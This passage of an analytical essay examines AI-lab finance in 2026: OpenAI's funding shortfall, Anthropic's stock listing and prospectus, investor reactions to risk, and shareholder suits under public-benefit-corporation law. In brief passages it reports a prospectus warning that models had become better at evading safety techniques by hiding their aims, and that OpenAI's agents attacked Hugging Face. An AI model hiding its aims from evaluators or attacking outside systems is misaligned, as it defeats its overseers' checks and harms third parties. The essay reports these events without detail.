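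OpenAI's $19 billion shortfall matters more than its lower valuation. To raise $30 billion, existing owners would have given up about 2.1% of the company at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI wanted in September, and 2.4% at $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that rate $19 billion would have lasted about five months.

Landymore, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that investors complained that OpenAI's accounts were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly. They also remembered that in September the company had given them an annualised revenue figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one from a month earlier. An adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients wanted to take part. Anthropic's listing gave investors another place to put their money, and an investor in both companies called OpenAI the listing's "biggest loser".

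None of these complaints was about safety, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and the company had dismissed three safety researchers in October. The dangers of AI may have contributed indirectly, since AI shares had fallen generally, partly because investors feared tougher regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

OpenAI's December 3 memo, which put revenue ahead of user numbers, came while the funding round was still open. No investor is known to have asked for it, but a lab's managers can see what investors want without being told. But investors also wanted lower spending and clearer accounts, which a lab can provide without releasing anything sooner.

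### Whether investors punish danger

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus dealt with risks, by Nolan's count. Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company described its safeguards as "incomplete" and admitted that people had already got around some of them.

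Investors still paid more per share than the banks had expected. The $1.5 trillion valuation was lower than some people had predicted, but the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 7% above the offer price. Amodei had been talking publicly for years about most of the dangers described in the prospectus, so investors may already have factored them into the price.

The table sets this beside some other cases.

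| Date | News | What investors did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Meta forecasts much higher AI spending | Meta's shares fall 11% in a day |
| January 2026 | xAI's chatbot, Grok, makes sexualised images of real people, and regulators investigate | xAI raises $20bn, $5bn more than it had sought |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the military's terms | Its valuation more than doubles by May |
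| June 2026 | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its best models | It lists in November at a higher valuation |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's annualised revenue turns out lower than investors thought | Shares in several of its suppliers fall 5% to 8% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Its shares are up about 8% that morning |

Investors reacted sharply to overspending and disappointing sales, but they did not obviously punish companies for being dangerous or cautious. Other news also affected most of these cases. For example, Meta reported a large tax charge on the same day as its forecast, and Anthropic's revenue grew unusually fast throughout 2026.

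*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward only visible safety measures. Anthropic refused the military, which led to a public court case and won the company admirers. But when the research group SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later, no investor seemed to care. The training delay in November fits the argument only partly. Customers hadn't seen the model, but Amodei announced the delay in a widely read essay. A lab that quietly spent six more weeks on testing would probably get no such credit.

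Investors punish a company for danger when the danger stops it from selling. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors cut Cruise's budget and later stopped funding its robotaxis. No AI lab has yet lost its main business this way, and even the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos lasted less than three weeks.

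A small chance of disaster is also hard to detect in a share price. A 1% chance of losing everything justifies a price only 1% lower, and Anthropic's shares moved by several times that in their first two days of trading. Share prices reflect the risk of human extinction even less well, because shareholders would not benefit from selling before it happened.

### What a stock market listing adds

Investors have complained that OpenAI's accounts are opaque. Quarterly results and mandatory disclosure of important problems should help. Anthropic's prospectus has already made its compute contracts, share classes and losses much clearer to the public. Outsiders will also be able to see whether a delayed model reduces its sales.

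Reporting results regularly also makes disappointments more visible. In June, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cited an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That requires growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year for four years from its annualised third-quarter revenue. The valuation has risen by half since June. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience.

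Investors who bought shares in the public offering can also sue for damages if the prospectus contained a serious error or omission, usually without having to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. This gives the company a reason to be frank about danger, but also to avoid precise safety promises, because a broken promise can be used as evidence in court.

Listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Delaware doesn't let people who own no shares sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purpose with profit, and if the company is private, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to do so. In May, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A small fund that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety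 could now bring a case, but it would be hard to win because the law gives directors broad protection.

Other public benefit corporations are a limited guide. Before Anthropic listed, the largest on the American market was Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies and was worth about $40 billion. Its shareholders voted almost unanimously in 2021 to make it a public benefit corporation, but Veeva seldom has to choose between its purpose and its sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because of its legal purpose. Strong demand for Anthropic's shares gives little sign of a large discount.

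Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how going public can harm a company's mission. It went public in 2015 with a certificate from a private body for its social and environmental standards. Two years later, after an activist investor criticised its spending, the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Etsy then gave up the certificate, because to keep it the company would have had to become a public benefit corporation. Etsy had no trust like Anthropic's, and its founders did not hold a controlling share. An activist would find Anthropic much harder to change, at least while its founders, employees and trustees want to resist.
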